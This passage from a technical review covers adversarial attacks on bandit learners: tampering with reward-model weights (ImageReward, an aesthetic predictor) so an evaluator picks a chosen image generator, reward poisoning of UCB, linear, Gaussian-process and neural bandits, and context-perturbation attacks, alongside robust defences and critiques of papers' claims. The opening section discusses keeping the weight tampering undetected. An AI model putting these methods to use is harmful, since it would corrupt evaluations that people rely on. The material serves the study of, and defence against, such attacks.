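In the image test, each prompt had its own log and its own attack. An attacker who posts a poisoned network online has to choose one file, but an evaluator will probably use it with many prompts. Hosseini and colleagues don't report whether a perturbation made for one prompt also works on another.

An attacker can combine the inequalities for all 30 prompts in one quadratic program. If the 30 separate perturbations had equal norms, were orthogonal and didn't affect each other's prompts, their sum would work for every prompt, and its norm would be √30, or roughly 5.5, times that of each one. The actual norm could be smaller if the generators differ in the same way from prompt to prompt. This is more likely for the aesthetic predictor, which ignores the prompt, than for ImageReward, whose 768 numbers depend on it.

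Whether the altered network still scores other images normally should depend on what δ exploits. If δ exploits sampling noise, as in the high-dimensional examples, scores for other images should barely change, which makes the tampering hard to notice. If δ uses a lasting difference between the generators, such as a typical colour palette, it should carry over to new prompts and images. It would also change the scores of many ordinary pictures in that style, which someone could notice.

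The second case may describe the aesthetic predictor better. IQA-PyTorch describes the predictor's inputs as embeddings normalised to length 1, which leave an attacker much less sampling noise to exploit. An assessor could check this by scoring a few thousand unrelated images with the original and the altered network, then comparing the average change in score for each generator.

### Is the change imperceptible?

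Hosseini and colleagues call their perturbations imperceptible, as they did in the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, which doesn't mention the two image scorers. They base the claim on the small norms in the synthetic experiments and on a three-dimensional plot of vectors from attacks on a model with 1,000 weights. They made the plot using principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. The perturbations did not simply point in the opposite direction to w, and the researchers concluded that the attack is subtle and hard for the bandit algorithm to detect.

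That conclusion doesn't follow, because any small attack of this kind is almost at right angles to w. In the example with a norm of 0.15, the angle between δ and w is about 99 degrees. The picture therefore shows that the attack is efficient, but not whether anyone would detect it. The bandit algorithm is poorly suited to detecting it because it receives only the scores and has no access to the weights.

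The paper does not give the norm of the perturbation in its image test. Based on the values in the table above, a perturbation of norm 0.1 would be about 9% of the norm of ImageReward's first linear layer but roughly 19 times the norm of its last. Training changes these values, so an assessor should calculate the ratio from the downloaded file. Anyone with a trusted copy of the original file can detect any change by comparing the two.

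An evaluator without such a copy has to look at the scores, where the attack may be quite visible. To keep the best of five generators from being chosen again after its first pull in 100 rounds, the attacker must raise the other four's average scores about 2.4 above the altered score of that generator's one image, assuming the four share the remaining pulls equally. Xu's code rescales ImageReward's output, apparently so that scores have a standard deviation of about 1, so a difference of 2.4 would be striking. If the attacker allows the best generator ten pulls, the required difference drops to about 0.3, which could easily pass for a real difference in quality. An attacker who wants to stay hidden is therefore better off with a success rate closer to 90% than 100%.

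No independent replication appears to exist. Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing the security of AI systems, lists the attack in its vulnerability catalogue as *High-Dim Bandit Reward Hijack* and notes that independent reproduction "is not documented". Its entry places the Openjourney attack in the aesthetic predictor's hidden layer, but the paper doesn't confirm this, and the predictor's first version has no hidden layer outside CLIP. Promptfoo also states that the attack doesn't require access to the evaluation data, but the attacker in the paper reads the whole log before calculating δ.

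## When altered rewards can and cannot mislead a learner

An attacker who can't alter the reward model may still be able to change the rewards before they reach the learner. This reward poisoning counts as efficient if the learner pulls the attacker's target arm in almost every round while the total size of the changes grows more slowly than the number of rounds T.

In most of these attacks, the attacker picks a false reward model under which the target arm is best and alters the rewards to match that model. A learner with sublinear regret then settles on the target. This works easily when the learner judges each arm separately, but it can fail when the rewards of one arm also affect the learner's predictions for the others.

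### Arms that the learner judges separately

Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, presented the first attack on UCB and epsilon-greedy that works without knowing the arms' true average rewards. The attacker lowers the rewards of every arm except the target, the one it wants the learner to choose. Raising the target's rewards would also make it look best, but the learner would then pull it in nearly every round, and the attacker would have to change the reward each time. With the other arms, the attacker has to change rewards only when the learner pulls them, which a good learner soon stops doing.

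An attacker who knew each arm's true average reward could subtract slightly more than that arm's lead over the target. Subtracting the same amount from every non-target arm works only if that amount exceeds the largest lead. An attacker who doesn't know the true averages has to track the rewards as they arrive. Each time UCB pulls a non-target arm, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to bring that arm's running average below the target's by a set margin.

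Suppose the target arm's average reward is 0.40 and the margin is 0.20 (invented numbers), so the other arm's average may be at most 0.20. That arm earns 0.70 on every pull, and the attacker did not alter the first one. On the second pull, the attacker has to lower the reward from 0.70 to −0.30. This change of 1.0 also makes up for the unaltered first pull. From the third pull on, the attacker only has to lower each reward to 0.20, a change of 0.5.

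Jun and colleagues proved that, with high probability, UCB then pulls each non-target arm at most

$$2 + \frac{9\sigma^2}{\Delta_0^2}\log T$$

times, where σ measures the noise in the rewards and $\Delta_0$ is the part of the margin that the attacker can choose. With three arms, 10,000 rounds and $\Delta_0 = \sigma$, at most 170 pulls miss the target. With $\Delta_0 = 3\sigma$, at most 22 do. The total cost grows like log T, or only like √(log T) if the attacker knows T in advance and sets the margin accordingly. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) achieves the slower rate without knowing T. Liu and Shroff showed that an attacker can steer any learner with sublinear regret in this setting, not just these two.

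*Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues, 2020) extends the plan to learners that see a context before each choice. Each arm has its own weights for the context, as in the earlier news website example, and the paper assumes that expected rewards lie between 0 and 1. The attacker replaces every non-target reward with random noise that averages zero, so the target is the best arm in every context. This works against any learner with sublinear regret. For LinUCB, the standard algorithm for linear rewards, the paper's bound on the number of non-target pulls grows with the square of log T.

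An attacker can also mislead LinUCB by changing only the contexts. When LinUCB is about to choose a non-target arm, the attacker multiplies the context by a large factor. If the factor is 5 and the reward is 0.8, the learner records that reward with the enlarged context and estimates that the arm would earn only 0.16 in the original one. Scaling the context doesn't change how LinUCB ranks the arms in that round, so the attack works only through the data the learner records. The attacker has to know a lower limit on the target arm's reward to choose the factor.

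### Shared parameters

In both of these reward attacks, a false reward for one arm affects only the learner's estimate for that arm. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2021) studies a learner whose estimates for different arms are linked. Each arm $a$ has a fixed feature vector $x_a$ and an expected reward $x_a^\top\theta^*$, where the unknown parameter vector $\theta^*$ is the same for every arm. A false reward for any arm shifts the learner's estimate of $\theta^*$, which changes its predictions for all the other arms.

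They call an environment attackable if, for every learner with sublinear regret, some attack makes it pull the target in almost all rounds at a total cost that grows more slowly than T. If the attack succeeds, the learner pulls the target nearly T times. The attacker can't afford to change all those rewards by a fixed amount, so the learner gets an accurate estimate of the target's true reward. The false parameter vector $\tilde\theta$ must therefore agree with the true one on the target, written $\tilde x$, and put every other arm below it:

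$$\tilde x^\top\tilde\theta = \tilde x^\top\theta^*, \qquad x_a^\top\tilde\theta < \tilde x^\top\theta^* \ \text{ for every other arm } a.$$

According to their theorem, an environment is attackable if and only if such a vector of length at most 1 exists. They find the vector with the largest winning margin by solving a convex quadratic program.

If $\tilde\theta$ exists, the attack succeeds because the attacker can generate the non-target rewards from it and leave the target's rewards alone. The learner then pulls the other arms in a vanishing share of the rounds, and the attacker changes each of those rewards by a limited amount. Conversely, Wang and colleagues show that the attack fails against LinUCB if no such vector exists. A successful attack would make LinUCB pull the target nearly T times. Its estimate of the target's reward would then be close to the truth and the target's exploration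 bonus would be almost zero, while the rarely pulled arms would have larger bonuses. The target could still have the highest total only if the estimated rewards of all the other arms were below its true reward. But then LinUCB's estimated parameter vector would meet the conditions for $\tilde\theta$, which contradicts the assumption that no such vector exists.

### Three arms in two dimensions

Their example has three arms with features (0, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 2). The true parameter vector is (1, 1), so the arms give rewards of 1, 3 and 1. The attacker wants the learner to pull the first arm.

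The false vector must have the form (α, 1) to keep the target arm's reward at 1. The other two arms then have rewards of 2 + α and 2 − α. These add up to 4, so at least one is 2 or more, which is higher than the target arm's reward.

| Parameter vector | Arm 1 (target) | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the true one | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| (−2, 1) | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, −0.01) | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

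Without arm 3, the vector (−2, 1) would make the environment attackable. With arm 3 present, the attacker has to drop the condition that the target keeps its reward. A vector like the last one in the table makes the target best, but only by turning its reward negative, which lowers the other two arms' rewards twice as fast. The attacker then has to change the reward by more than 1 in almost every round, for a total change of over 10,000 in 10,000 rounds.

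Whether an environment is attackable can also depend on the theorem's length limit. With only the first two arms, every false vector that works is longer than the true one, so the environment is unattackable under the theorem if the true vector already has length 1. Wang and colleagues suggest dividing all the vectors by 10 to meet their limits, which allows a long enough false vector. The limit also undermines their corollary that independent arms are always attackable. The proof lowers the other arms' rewards as far as necessary, but the limit may not allow this if the target's own reward is strongly negative.

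If we ignore the length limit, a target with a positive reward is protected exactly when some weighted average of the other arms' feature vectors points in the same direction as the target's and is at least as long. This simpler test is this reference's own derivation from the theorem. In the example, the average of arms 2 and 3 is (0, 2), twice the target's (0, 1), so any false vector that gives the target a reward of 1 must give the other two an average reward of 2.

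This protection disappears in two common situations. If the arms' vectors are linearly independent, as a handful of arms with hundreds of features normally are, no weighted average of the others can point in the same direction as the target's vector. If every vector has length 1, an average of several different ones is always shorter than the target's. Rescaling arms 2 and 3 to length 1 makes the example attackable, because the vector (0, 1) then gives them rewards of 0.89 against the target's 1. Wang and colleagues simulated 30 arms with ten-feature vectors rescaled to length 1, so only targets with a zero or negative average reward could have been protected.

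The learner also has to use the features. "Unattackable" means only that at least one learner with sublinear regret can resist. Plain UCB, which keeps a separate average for each arm, can't resist even in the three-arm example, because the attacker can push the averages of arms 2 and 3 below 1 without affecting arm 1. The evaluator of image generators therefore has no protection of this kind.

### The same target through a change of weights

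An attacker who edits the reward model's weights before the run can promote the first arm in this example, because the altered model also changes the target's reward in every round without further edits. But the initial edit has to be large. The following calculation is this report's own.

For weights $(\theta_1, \theta_2)$, the first arm beats the other two if $\theta_2 > 2\theta_2 + \theta_1$ and $\theta_2 > 2\theta_2 - \theta_1$, which together mean $\theta_2 < -|\theta_1|$. The vectors that satisfy this condition form a downward-opening wedge with its tip at the origin. The true vector (1, 1) lies directly opposite one edge of the wedge, so the closest point is the tip, at a distance of √2 (about 1.41), the length of the true vector. At the tip all the weights are zero and the arms tie, so a strict win requires a slightly larger change. The change (−1, −1.01), with a norm of 1.42, produces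 the last row of the table.

Removing the third arm hardly changes this. The attack then has to close a gap of 2 between the first and second arms, whose features are √2 apart, so the smallest weight change again has norm 2/√2 = √2. The third arm makes reward poisoning infeasible without making the weight attack noticeably harder, so an environment can be safe from reward poisoning but still vulnerable to the weight attack.

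The edit is this large because the example, unlike the high-dimensional cases discussed earlier, has no variation that the reward model ignores.

### What the attacker has to know

The attacker may not know the target's true reward, which the false vector has to match, sometimes closely. If the third arm in the example had the features (−0.9, 0), the environment would be attackable, but only with values of α between −1.11 and −1.

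Wang and colleagues solve this with a two-stage attack. In the first stage, the attacker fakes all the rewards so that the target looks best, and records the target's true rewards as the learner pulls it. In the second, the attacker uses this record to test whether the environment is attackable and, if it is, calculates a false vector and fakes only the non-target rewards. Against LinUCB, the first stage should last about √T rounds, which makes the total change to the rewards of order $T^{3/4}$ up to logarithmic factors. For 10,000 rounds, the first stage lasts 100 rounds and the total change is on the order of 1,000.

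At the start of the second stage, the learner's records still contain the fake rewards for the target from the first stage. The attacker offsets all of them with a single altered reward the first time the learner pulls the target again. If 100 fake rewards were each 0.5 too high, this one reward has to be about 50 below normal. Anyone who looked at the log would notice it, and a learner that accepts only rewards within a fixed range would reject it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a learner could detect the change in rewards between the stages.

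They also attacked Robust Phase Elimination, a linear bandit algorithm designed to tolerate corrupted rewards. Its guarantee covers total corruption that grows more slowly than √T (about 100 for 10,000 rounds). The attack's total corruption was of order $T^{4/5}$ (about 1,600), so the result doesn't contradict the guarantee. In their simulations, this algorithm took more corruption to attack than LinUCB and pulled the target arm less often.

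Knowledge matters more when the learner chooses combinations, such as a list of articles or a route through a network. *Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits* (Balasubramanian, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives a test for this case that also covers nonlinear rewards. In the test, the attacker sets the outcomes of all items outside the target combination to zero. If the target then beats every other combination, the attack can succeed with limited manipulation, but if another combination still beats it, the attack cannot. The paper does not resolve ties. Suppose two actions depend on the same item, but one earns twice as much from it, and the attacker's target is the other. The attacker can't lower the better action's reward without also lowering the target's, so the attacker can't make the target look better.

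They also constructed an environment that attackers can control if they know it in advance, but not if they have to learn about it during the attack. So no general method like the two-stage attack can exist for combinations.

### Attacks on curved reward functions

Han and Scarlett (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Gaussian Process Bandits*, dropped the assumption of a linear reward. The learner searches a continuous range of options, such as the settings of a robot, for the one with the highest reward. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the reward of every option from the rewards seen so far. A function called a kernel determines how closely the rewards of any two options are related. The main algorithm they attacked, GP-UCB, adapts UCB to these predictions.

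The attacker wants the learner to choose points inside a target region. The attack replaces the true reward function f with a false one, $\tilde f$, by adding the difference to each reward. Their Theorem 1 lists three conditions that are enough for success:

1. Every point whose false reward is within Δ of the highest lies in the target region, and the true and false rewards are equal there.
2. The true and false rewards never differ by more than $B_0$.
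3. The false function is smooth enough for the learner's guarantee to apply. The measure is a norm defined by the kernel, which is larger for functions that are taller or vary more sharply.

Like the requirement on the target's reward in the linear case, the first condition ensures that the attacker doesn't have to alter rewards once the learner has reached the target. If the learner would make at most $N_0$ choices that are more than Δ below the best without an attack, the attack changes rewards by at most $B_0N_0$ in total. For GP-UCB with a sufficiently smooth kernel, $N_0$ can grow as slowly as √T or even $T^{0.1}$. For an algorithm that permanently rules out inferior points, it need not grow with T. Misleading a fast learner therefore takes less total change to the rewards, since it spends fewer rounds outside the target region.

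Han and Scarlett tried several ways to build the false function. Suppose the reward peaks at 1.0 outside the target region and at 0.8 inside it. The subtraction attack subtracts a smooth bump to remove the outside peak, which meets all three conditions if the smoothness limit leaves enough room for the bump. The clipping attack caps every outside reward a margin below 0.8, say at 0.7, so a point that earns 0.5 keeps its reward. Clipping creates sharp corners that can violate the third condition, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Both attacks require the attacker to know f. An attacker who doesn't know f can subtract the same large amount from every outside reward, but this usually requires a larger total change to the rewards.

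These attacks were tested on 11 reward functions with one to six dimensions, over 100 or 250 rounds. For most functions, some version of the attack succeeded with a total change to the rewards no larger than about the difference between the function's highest and lowest values. Over 100 rounds, that averages about 1% of the difference or less per round. Clipping was usually the most efficient attack, although it lacks a guarantee.

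When the margin between the target region's peak reward and the clipped rewards outside it was too small, the attacks were ineffective and required a large total change to the rewards. If there is no margin, GP-UCB keeps returning to the clipped area, and the attacker has to alter the reward each time.

### Why complexity does not predict difficulty

A smooth bowl-shaped reward function with a single peak was among the difficult cases to attack, despite its simplicity. The reward rose throughout the target region and kept rising beyond its edge, so the attacker couldn't lower the rewards just outside the region without either leaving a higher point there or changing rewards inside it. Clipping also turned the top of the function into a large plateau, which the learner probably spent a long time exploring. Subtracting a constant worked best here because the area outside the region still sloped.

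A function with many peaks can be easier to attack, because the target region may already contain a peak and the attacker only has to remove the higher ones. The target's location also matters. When Han and Scarlett used a different range and target region for a wavy test function, with the second-best peak outside the target, the attack became harder. They expect no direct relationship between the norm of a reward function and the difficulty of attacking it, because a higher norm allows more peaks that an attacker can use but also allows functions that are harder to manipulate.

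The attacks consistently worked better against learners with smoother kernels. These learners use each reward to predict rewards over a wider area, so they explore less.

Han and Scarlett's three conditions are sufficient for an attack to succeed, but not necessary. An attack could still work if the true and false functions differed enormously at a point the learner never tries, and clipping succeeds without the third condition. Han and Scarlett consider the first condition the closest to necessary, but even without it an attacker might do enough damage before the budget runs out. They wrote that necessary conditions seemed to be missing even for linear bandits, although Wang and colleagues had given one the year before. Neither paper gives a necessary condition for Gaussian processes, so failing to find a suitable false function doesn't prove that the learner is safe.

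### From kernels to wide networks

A very wide network that stays close to its linearisation makes predictions through its tangent kernel. The theorem for Gaussian processes could therefore carry over to such a network, although Han and Scarlett tested only standard smooth kernels. The theorem requires a limit on the number of clearly inferior choices, and a regret guarantee provides one, because a learner with regret R makes at most R/Δ choices that are at least Δ below the best. Suppose R is 200 and Δ is 0.1. The learner then makes at most 2,000 such choices, and an attacker who changes each of those rewards by at most 0.5 makes a total change of at most 1,000.

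By this reasoning, which is this reference's own, NeuralUCB's regret of roughly √T would allow an efficient attack on a fixed set of arms if the false rewards satisfied the assumptions behind the regret guarantee, including that rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the arms' features change from round to round, the target must also be the best arm under the false rewards in every context.

A wide network also lacks the protection that the linear learner had in the three-arm example. The features of arms 2 and 3 added up to four times those of arm 1, so their rewards had to do the same. In a very wide ReLU network, the tangent features are linearly independent as long as no two of the original vectors are parallel. The attacker can then lower the rewards of arms 2 and 3 and leave arm 1 unchanged, limited only by how sharply the false function may vary. This argument doesn't cover networks of ordinary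 width or networks that move far from their linearisation during training, and none of the works discussed here gives a necessary condition for them.

### Learners that plan several steps ahead

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest test of these conditions on learned features. It covers linear Markov decision processes, in which an action affects both the immediate reward and the situation the learner faces next. Rewards and transitions are linear in a set of features, which may come from a neural network.

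The condition for episodic reinforcement learning extends the one for linear bandits and reduces to it when each episode has one step. The false rewards must equal the true ones wherever the learner follows the attacker's chosen behaviour, and that behaviour must have the highest long-term value in every situation it leads to. The attack can succeed with limited changes to the rewards if and only if a quadratic program finds false rewards that meet both requirements, with the chosen behaviour ahead by a positive margin.

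They trained networks to produce linear features for three simulated control tasks, including a two-legged running robot and a pendulum. For each task they collected 100 versions that the program classed as vulnerable and 100 it classed as robust. The attacker achieved the intended behaviour in 97% to 100% of the vulnerable versions and 7% to 12% of the robust ones.

The classification applies to the learned features, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues note that it may not hold for the original nonlinear task. Because training is partly random, the same task was classified as vulnerable in some training runs and robust in others. Anyone applying the test to a network's features would have to repeat it after every retraining.

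## Attacks on learners that train their own network

Because NeuralUCB trains its network during the run, an attacker has to change the contexts or rewards from which it learns. How such changes spread depends on the score that NeuralUCB gives an arm with context x:

$$f(x;\theta) + \nu\sqrt{g(x)^\top Z^{-1} g(x)}$$

Here f(x;θ) is the network's predicted reward, and g(x) is the arm's tangent features divided by the square root of the network's width. The matrix Z starts as the identity, and each pull adds the pulled arm's $g g^\top$ to it. The square-root term measures the learner's uncertainty about the arm, and the constant ν sets the weight of that uncertainty. Pulling an arm lowers the learner's uncertainty about it and about any arm with similar tangent features.

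### How false data affect prediction and exploration

Suppose that g has only two entries, ν is 1, and the learner has pulled an arm with g = (1, 0) eight times. The bonus for that arm is now $1/\sqrt{9}$, or 0.33, while an untried arm with g = (0, 1) still has a bonus of 1. If an attacker had altered the contexts so that all eight pulls appeared to have g = (0, 1), the bonuses would be swapped. The network would also have learned the first arm's eight rewards as rewards for the untried arm. The learner's reward estimate for the untried arm would then be wrong, and the small bonus would do little to make the learner try it.

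False rewards don't enter Z directly, but they change the network's weights, and the tangent features depend on those weights. Qi, Ban and colleagues, in *Robust Neural Contextual Bandit against Adversarial Corruptions* (2024), point out that with ReLU units even a small change to the rewards can alter these features drastically. The effect should fade in very wide networks that stay close to their linearisation. False rewards and false contexts both influence which arms the learner pulls next, and so which data it collects.

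In Qi and colleagues' analysis, false rewards add a term of order $C\sqrt{\tilde d\,T}$ to NeuralUCB's regret bound, where C is the sum of the absolute changes to the rewards. The effective dimension $\tilde d$ is roughly the number of directions in which the tangent features vary substantially. Over 10,000 rounds, √T is 100, so a C of about 100 pushes the bound past the regret of a learner that gets every round wrong.

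### Changing the contexts without seeing the rewards

Telikani and Gandomi's AdvBandit, which observes only the contexts and the learner's choices, attacks in four steps:

1. It watches the first 400 of 5,000 rounds and trains a surrogate, a network that imitates the learner. The surrogate estimates a reward and an uncertainty for each arm, adds them, and converts the totals into choice probabilities. Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible. AdvBandit retrains the surrogate every 100 rounds on the latest 400.
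2. It decides whether the current round is worth attacking. It rates the round on the estimated chance of success, the estimated gap between the best and worst arms, and how far a defence would probably trust the input. The lowest of the three weighted ratings counts. With 200 attacks to spend over 5,000 rounds, AdvBandit attacks roughly the top 4% of rounds.
3. It sets the trade-off between effect and detectability. One weight favours success, another keeps the network's gradients within their usual range, and the third keeps successive changes similar. The attacker runs its own bandit algorithm, GP-UCB, to learn from earlier attacks which weights work best, hence the "nested bandit" in the paper's title.
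4. It picks the arm with the lowest estimated reward as the target. It then takes 100 small gradient steps through the surrogate to make that arm the likely choice, without changing any feature by more than 0.3.

Telikani and Gandomi don't give the scale of the features, which determines whether a change of 0.3 is small. The theory behind NeuralUCB assumes context vectors of length 1. With 20 features, a typical entry would then be about 0.22, and changing every feature by 0.3 would move the context by more than its own length.

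Much of the attack's effect comes from the surrogate. In one set of tests, random context changes led to a total victim regret of 134. Choosing the best of 500 random changes according to the surrogate raised this to 312, and the gradient steps raised it to 673. Timing also mattered, since using the same method in randomly chosen rounds led to a regret of only 289.

### Results against five learners

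Telikani and Gandomi tested the attack on restaurant ratings from Yelp, film ratings from MovieLens, and Disin, a collection of real and fake news articles. In each round the learner chose among ten items. One of them, a badly rated restaurant or film or a fake article, gave a reward of 1, and the other nine gave 0. The standard limit was 200 attacks in 5,000 rounds.

| Victim | Type of learner | Attack success on Yelp | Other figure in the paper |
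|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralUCB | Bonus from the whole network's gradients | 78.8% | 57.8% |
| Neural-LinUCB | Bonus from the last layer only | 76.6% | None |
| NeuralTS | Random draws around the predictions | 66.0% | None |
| RobustBandit | Linear, designed for corrupted data | 58.2% | 41% |
| R-NeuralUCB | Neural, designed for corrupted rewards | 53.4% | 42% |

The learners designed for corrupted data resisted the attack best, but it still succeeded about half the time. A learner choosing at random would pick the target in 10% of rounds.

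In their introduction, Telikani and Gandomi claim that AdvBandit causes 2.8 times as much regret as other attacks and multiplies the share of target pulls by 1.7 to 2.5. They support the second claim with target-pull ratios of 0.47 to 0.55 against R-NeuralUCB, compared with 0.21 to 0.33 for the best rival attack. These are presumably shares of the attacked rounds. Some of the rivals were designed for linear bandits, image classifiers or graph networks rather than for this task.

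The first claim is harder to confirm because the paper's results differ between tables. For R-NeuralUCB on Yelp with the standard budget, the victim's regret is 673, 684, 616, 573 or 393, depending on the table. In the table with 393, the best rival attack caused a regret of 231, so AdvBandit caused 1.7 times as much. Across all the budgets in that table, the ratio ranged from 1.3 to 1.9. Another table lists 616 for AdvBandit and 211 for one rival, a ratio of 2.9.

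If the regret figure of 673 is right, most of the regret came from rounds that were not attacked. A single wrong pull adds at most 1, so the 200 attacked rounds can account for at most 200. The run with random changes suggests that ordinary mistakes add no more than about 134. More than 300 would then come from unattacked rounds in which the learner acted on what it had learned from the false contexts.

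But another result casts doubt on these regret figures. In one test, AdvBandit attacked every round and reportedly succeeded in 51% of them. Each success reduces the learner's reward by 1, so the regret over the 4,600 rounds after the initial observation should be at least 2,300, but the table gives 721. Either the success rate or the regret must be mislabeled. The experiments are better evidence that the attack works than of how much damage it does.

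### What the budget and the feedback mean

The written definition of the attack budget limits the total change, but the printed algorithm limits the number of attacked rounds, and the difference is large. If the attacker changes all ten arms' contexts by the full 0.3, each attacked round adds 3 to the total. A budget of 200 would then cover only 67 rounds under the written definition, while the printed algorithm would allow 200 rounds and a total change of up to 600.

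If the attacker changes only one arm's context, 200 rounds use at most 60. This reading is also supported by the paper's statement that AdvBandit perturbs "the chosen arm's context", although the attacker can't know which arm that will be before the learner chooses. The paper says that two of the rival attacks changed the contexts in every round, so it is unclear whether the comparisons gave every attack the same budget.

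It is also unclear how AdvBandit measures the success of each attack, which it must do to improve its trade-off weights. Telikani and Gandomi describe this feedback as the learner's regret under the true contexts, but calculating it requires rewards that their attacker can't see. Elsewhere they suggest a simpler signal, whether the learner pulled the target arm, which the attacker can observe. If the experiments used the true regret, they overstate what such an attacker could do.

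The surrogate's training depends only on the sum of estimated reward and uncertainty, so two surrogates can predict the same choices but split that sum differently. AdvBandit uses only the reward estimate to choose its target and measure the gap between arms. It may therefore target an arm with low uncertainty instead of one with a truly low reward. This mistake matters little in these datasets because nine of the ten arms are equally bad.

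### A margin with the wrong sign

Telikani and Gandomi also state a theorem that the victim's regret grows at least in proportion to the number of attacks, apart from smaller terms. The theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that they change at a limited rate as the context changes, and that the surrogate can represent the victim's behaviour. The central quantity is the "attackability margin".

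$$\alpha = \Delta - 2L\varepsilon,$$

where Δ is the best arm's lead over the target in true reward, L is the largest change in reward per unit change in context, and ε is the limit on each feature's change. According to the paper, a positive margin means that the attacker can close the gap.

The paper's condition means the opposite for a learner that predicts rewards accurately and has small bonuses. Suppose the best arm leads by 0.5, L is 1 and ε is 0.1. False contexts can make the best arm look worse and the target look better by at most 0.1 each, so the best arm still leads by at least 0.3, which is exactly the margin. With ε = 0 the margin is even larger, so under the paper's condition an attack could succeed without changing anything. The proof depends on this condition, so it doesn't establish the lower bound on regret.

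The theory of the surrogate doesn't fit the experiments either. It requires at least as many observations as the surrogate has parameters, up to constant and logarithmic factors, but the experiments used 400 observations for 10,433 parameters. Ignoring constants, this gives an error bound of √(10,433/400), or about 5, on a difference in probabilities that can't exceed 1. In practice the surrogate seems to have matched its victims much more closely than the bound guarantees, but no theorem explains why.

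### R-NeuralUCB and uncertain observations

Qi and colleagues designed R-NeuralUCB to handle false rewards. The learner can't identify which rewards are false, so it limits the influence of observations that could do the most harm. A single false reward can shift a prediction a long way when the learner has little similar data, but has hardly any effect among hundreds of similar observations.

When R-NeuralUCB evaluates a candidate arm, it gives each past observation the weight

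$$w = \min\left(1,\; \alpha\,\frac{u_{\min}^2}{u_{\text{past}}\; u_{\text{candidate}}}\right).$$

Here $u_{\text{past}}$ is the learner's uncertainty about the past arm at the time it pulled that arm, $u_{\text{candidate}}$ is its current uncertainty about the candidate, and $u_{\min}$ is the lowest uncertainty among the current candidates. The constant α (unrelated to the margin above) scales the weights. This version omits another constant that rescales the uncertainties in the denominator.

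If α is 1 and a familiar candidate has an uncertainty of 0.2, a past observation with an uncertainty of 0.2 gets full weight, while one with 0.8 gets a weight of 0.25. For an unfamiliar candidate with an uncertainty of 0.4, the same observations get weights of 0.5 and 0.125. Honest observations of rarely tried arms also lose weight, which slows learning even when nobody is attacking.

R-NeuralUCB weights observations differently for each candidate arm, so it trains a separate copy of the network for each one before choosing. Each copy minimises the weighted squared error plus a penalty for moving away from the random initial parameters, at which every prediction is zero. The penalty keeps predictions for unfamiliar arms close to zero. The observation weights also enter the matrix used to compute the exploration bonus, so discounted observations reduce the bonus less, and the learner is more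 likely to try the arm again.

Ten arms and 10,000 rounds would require about 100,000 training runs. To save time in their experiments, Qi and colleagues started each copy from the previous round's network and trained it on a small, fixed number of observations.

### How much the regret bound promises

The corruption-dependent part of R-NeuralUCB's regret bound is of order $C\tilde d/\beta$, where β is the smallest value of the fraction in the weight formula during the run. This seems better than NeuralUCB's $C\sqrt{\tilde d\,T}$ because it doesn't contain T. R-NeuralUCB also doesn't need to know C in advance, unlike NeuralUCB-WGD, a simpler version that trains a single weighted network.

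Qi and colleagues argue that 1/β can stay bounded as T grows if the contexts lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, but this reference's own calculation from the definition suggests otherwise. In the simplest case, every arm has the same tangent features, of length 1, and the learner's uncertainty falls from 1 at the first pull to 0.01 at the 10,000th. In the last round, the fraction for the first observation is 0.01² / (1 × 0.01) = 0.01. So 1/β is at least 100, which is √T, and the bound still contains the factor that seemed to have been removed.

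Reward poisoning leads to the same conclusion. Suppose two arms have true rewards of 0.7 and 0.4, and without an attack the learner's regret over a million rounds is at most 2,000. An attacker lowers the better arm's reward to 0.2 whenever the learner pulls it. The other arm then appears better by 0.2, so the learner pulls the better arm at most 10,000 times, and C, the total change to the rewards, is at most 5,000. The true regret is at least 297,000. A bound that simply added C to √T would give about 6,000 before constants, and the discrepancy would widen as T grew. A learner that isn't given C cannot achieve such a bound if its regret is of order √T when nobody attacks. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the effective dimension can also grow with T, so their bound could reach or exceed order T.

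Qi and colleagues' second theoretical change allows contexts to repeat. Earlier analyses of neural bandits generally assume that no context recurs, because a repeat makes the tangent kernel singular. This is unrealistic for a website with returning visitors, and an attacker could deliberately break the assumption by submitting duplicates. Qi and colleagues build the kernel from only the distinct contexts. Weights that give the right reward for one context also give it for an exact copy, so the analysis still covers duplicates. Near-duplicates remain a problem because they make the kernel's smallest eigenvalue tiny, and the theorem requires a wider network as that eigenvalue shrinks.

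### Tests with corrupted rewards

Qi and colleagues ran 10,000 rounds on each of three datasets, using two-layer networks with a width of 200. On MovieLens they exaggerated the ratings, turning those of at least 0.5 into 1 and the rest into 0. On Amazon reviews they did the reverse. They corrupted each reward with a probability of 20% in one test and 50% in another. On MNIST, where the learner identifies handwritten digits, they swapped the labels in 2,000 or 4,000 randomly chosen rounds, for example changing a 2 to a 7.

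R-NeuralUCB had the lowest regret on all three datasets, ahead of NeuralUCB-WGD, the ordinary neural learners and two linear learners. However, most of the benefit may come from weighting the observations, and little from the separate networks. With 2,000 corrupted rounds on MNIST, R-NeuralUCB's regret was 1,989 (standard deviation 67) at its best setting, and NeuralUCB-WGD's was 2,103 (standard deviation 119). With stronger exploration, NeuralUCB-WGD had lower regret than R-NeuralUCB, at 2,510 against 2,793.

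None of these tests aimed the corruption at a particular action. Exaggerating film ratings even preserves much of their order, since high ratings rise and low ones fall. A real attacker would choose a target action and lower the rewards of the others. The experiments therefore show that R-NeuralUCB copes with heavy noise, but not that it can withstand a planned attack.

They also don't cover false contexts. After an AdvBandit attack, the learner stores a true reward with a false context, which has the same effect on training as a false reward for that context. R-NeuralUCB's weights could limit this lasting damage, but they can't prevent the wrong choice in the attacked round, because even a perfectly trained network would receive the wrong inputs. The version that Telikani and Gandomi attacked may differ from the original, since they describe it as NeuralUCB with a "trust-weight mechanism"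 and don't mention separate networks for each arm.

### Weighting for other nonlinear rewards

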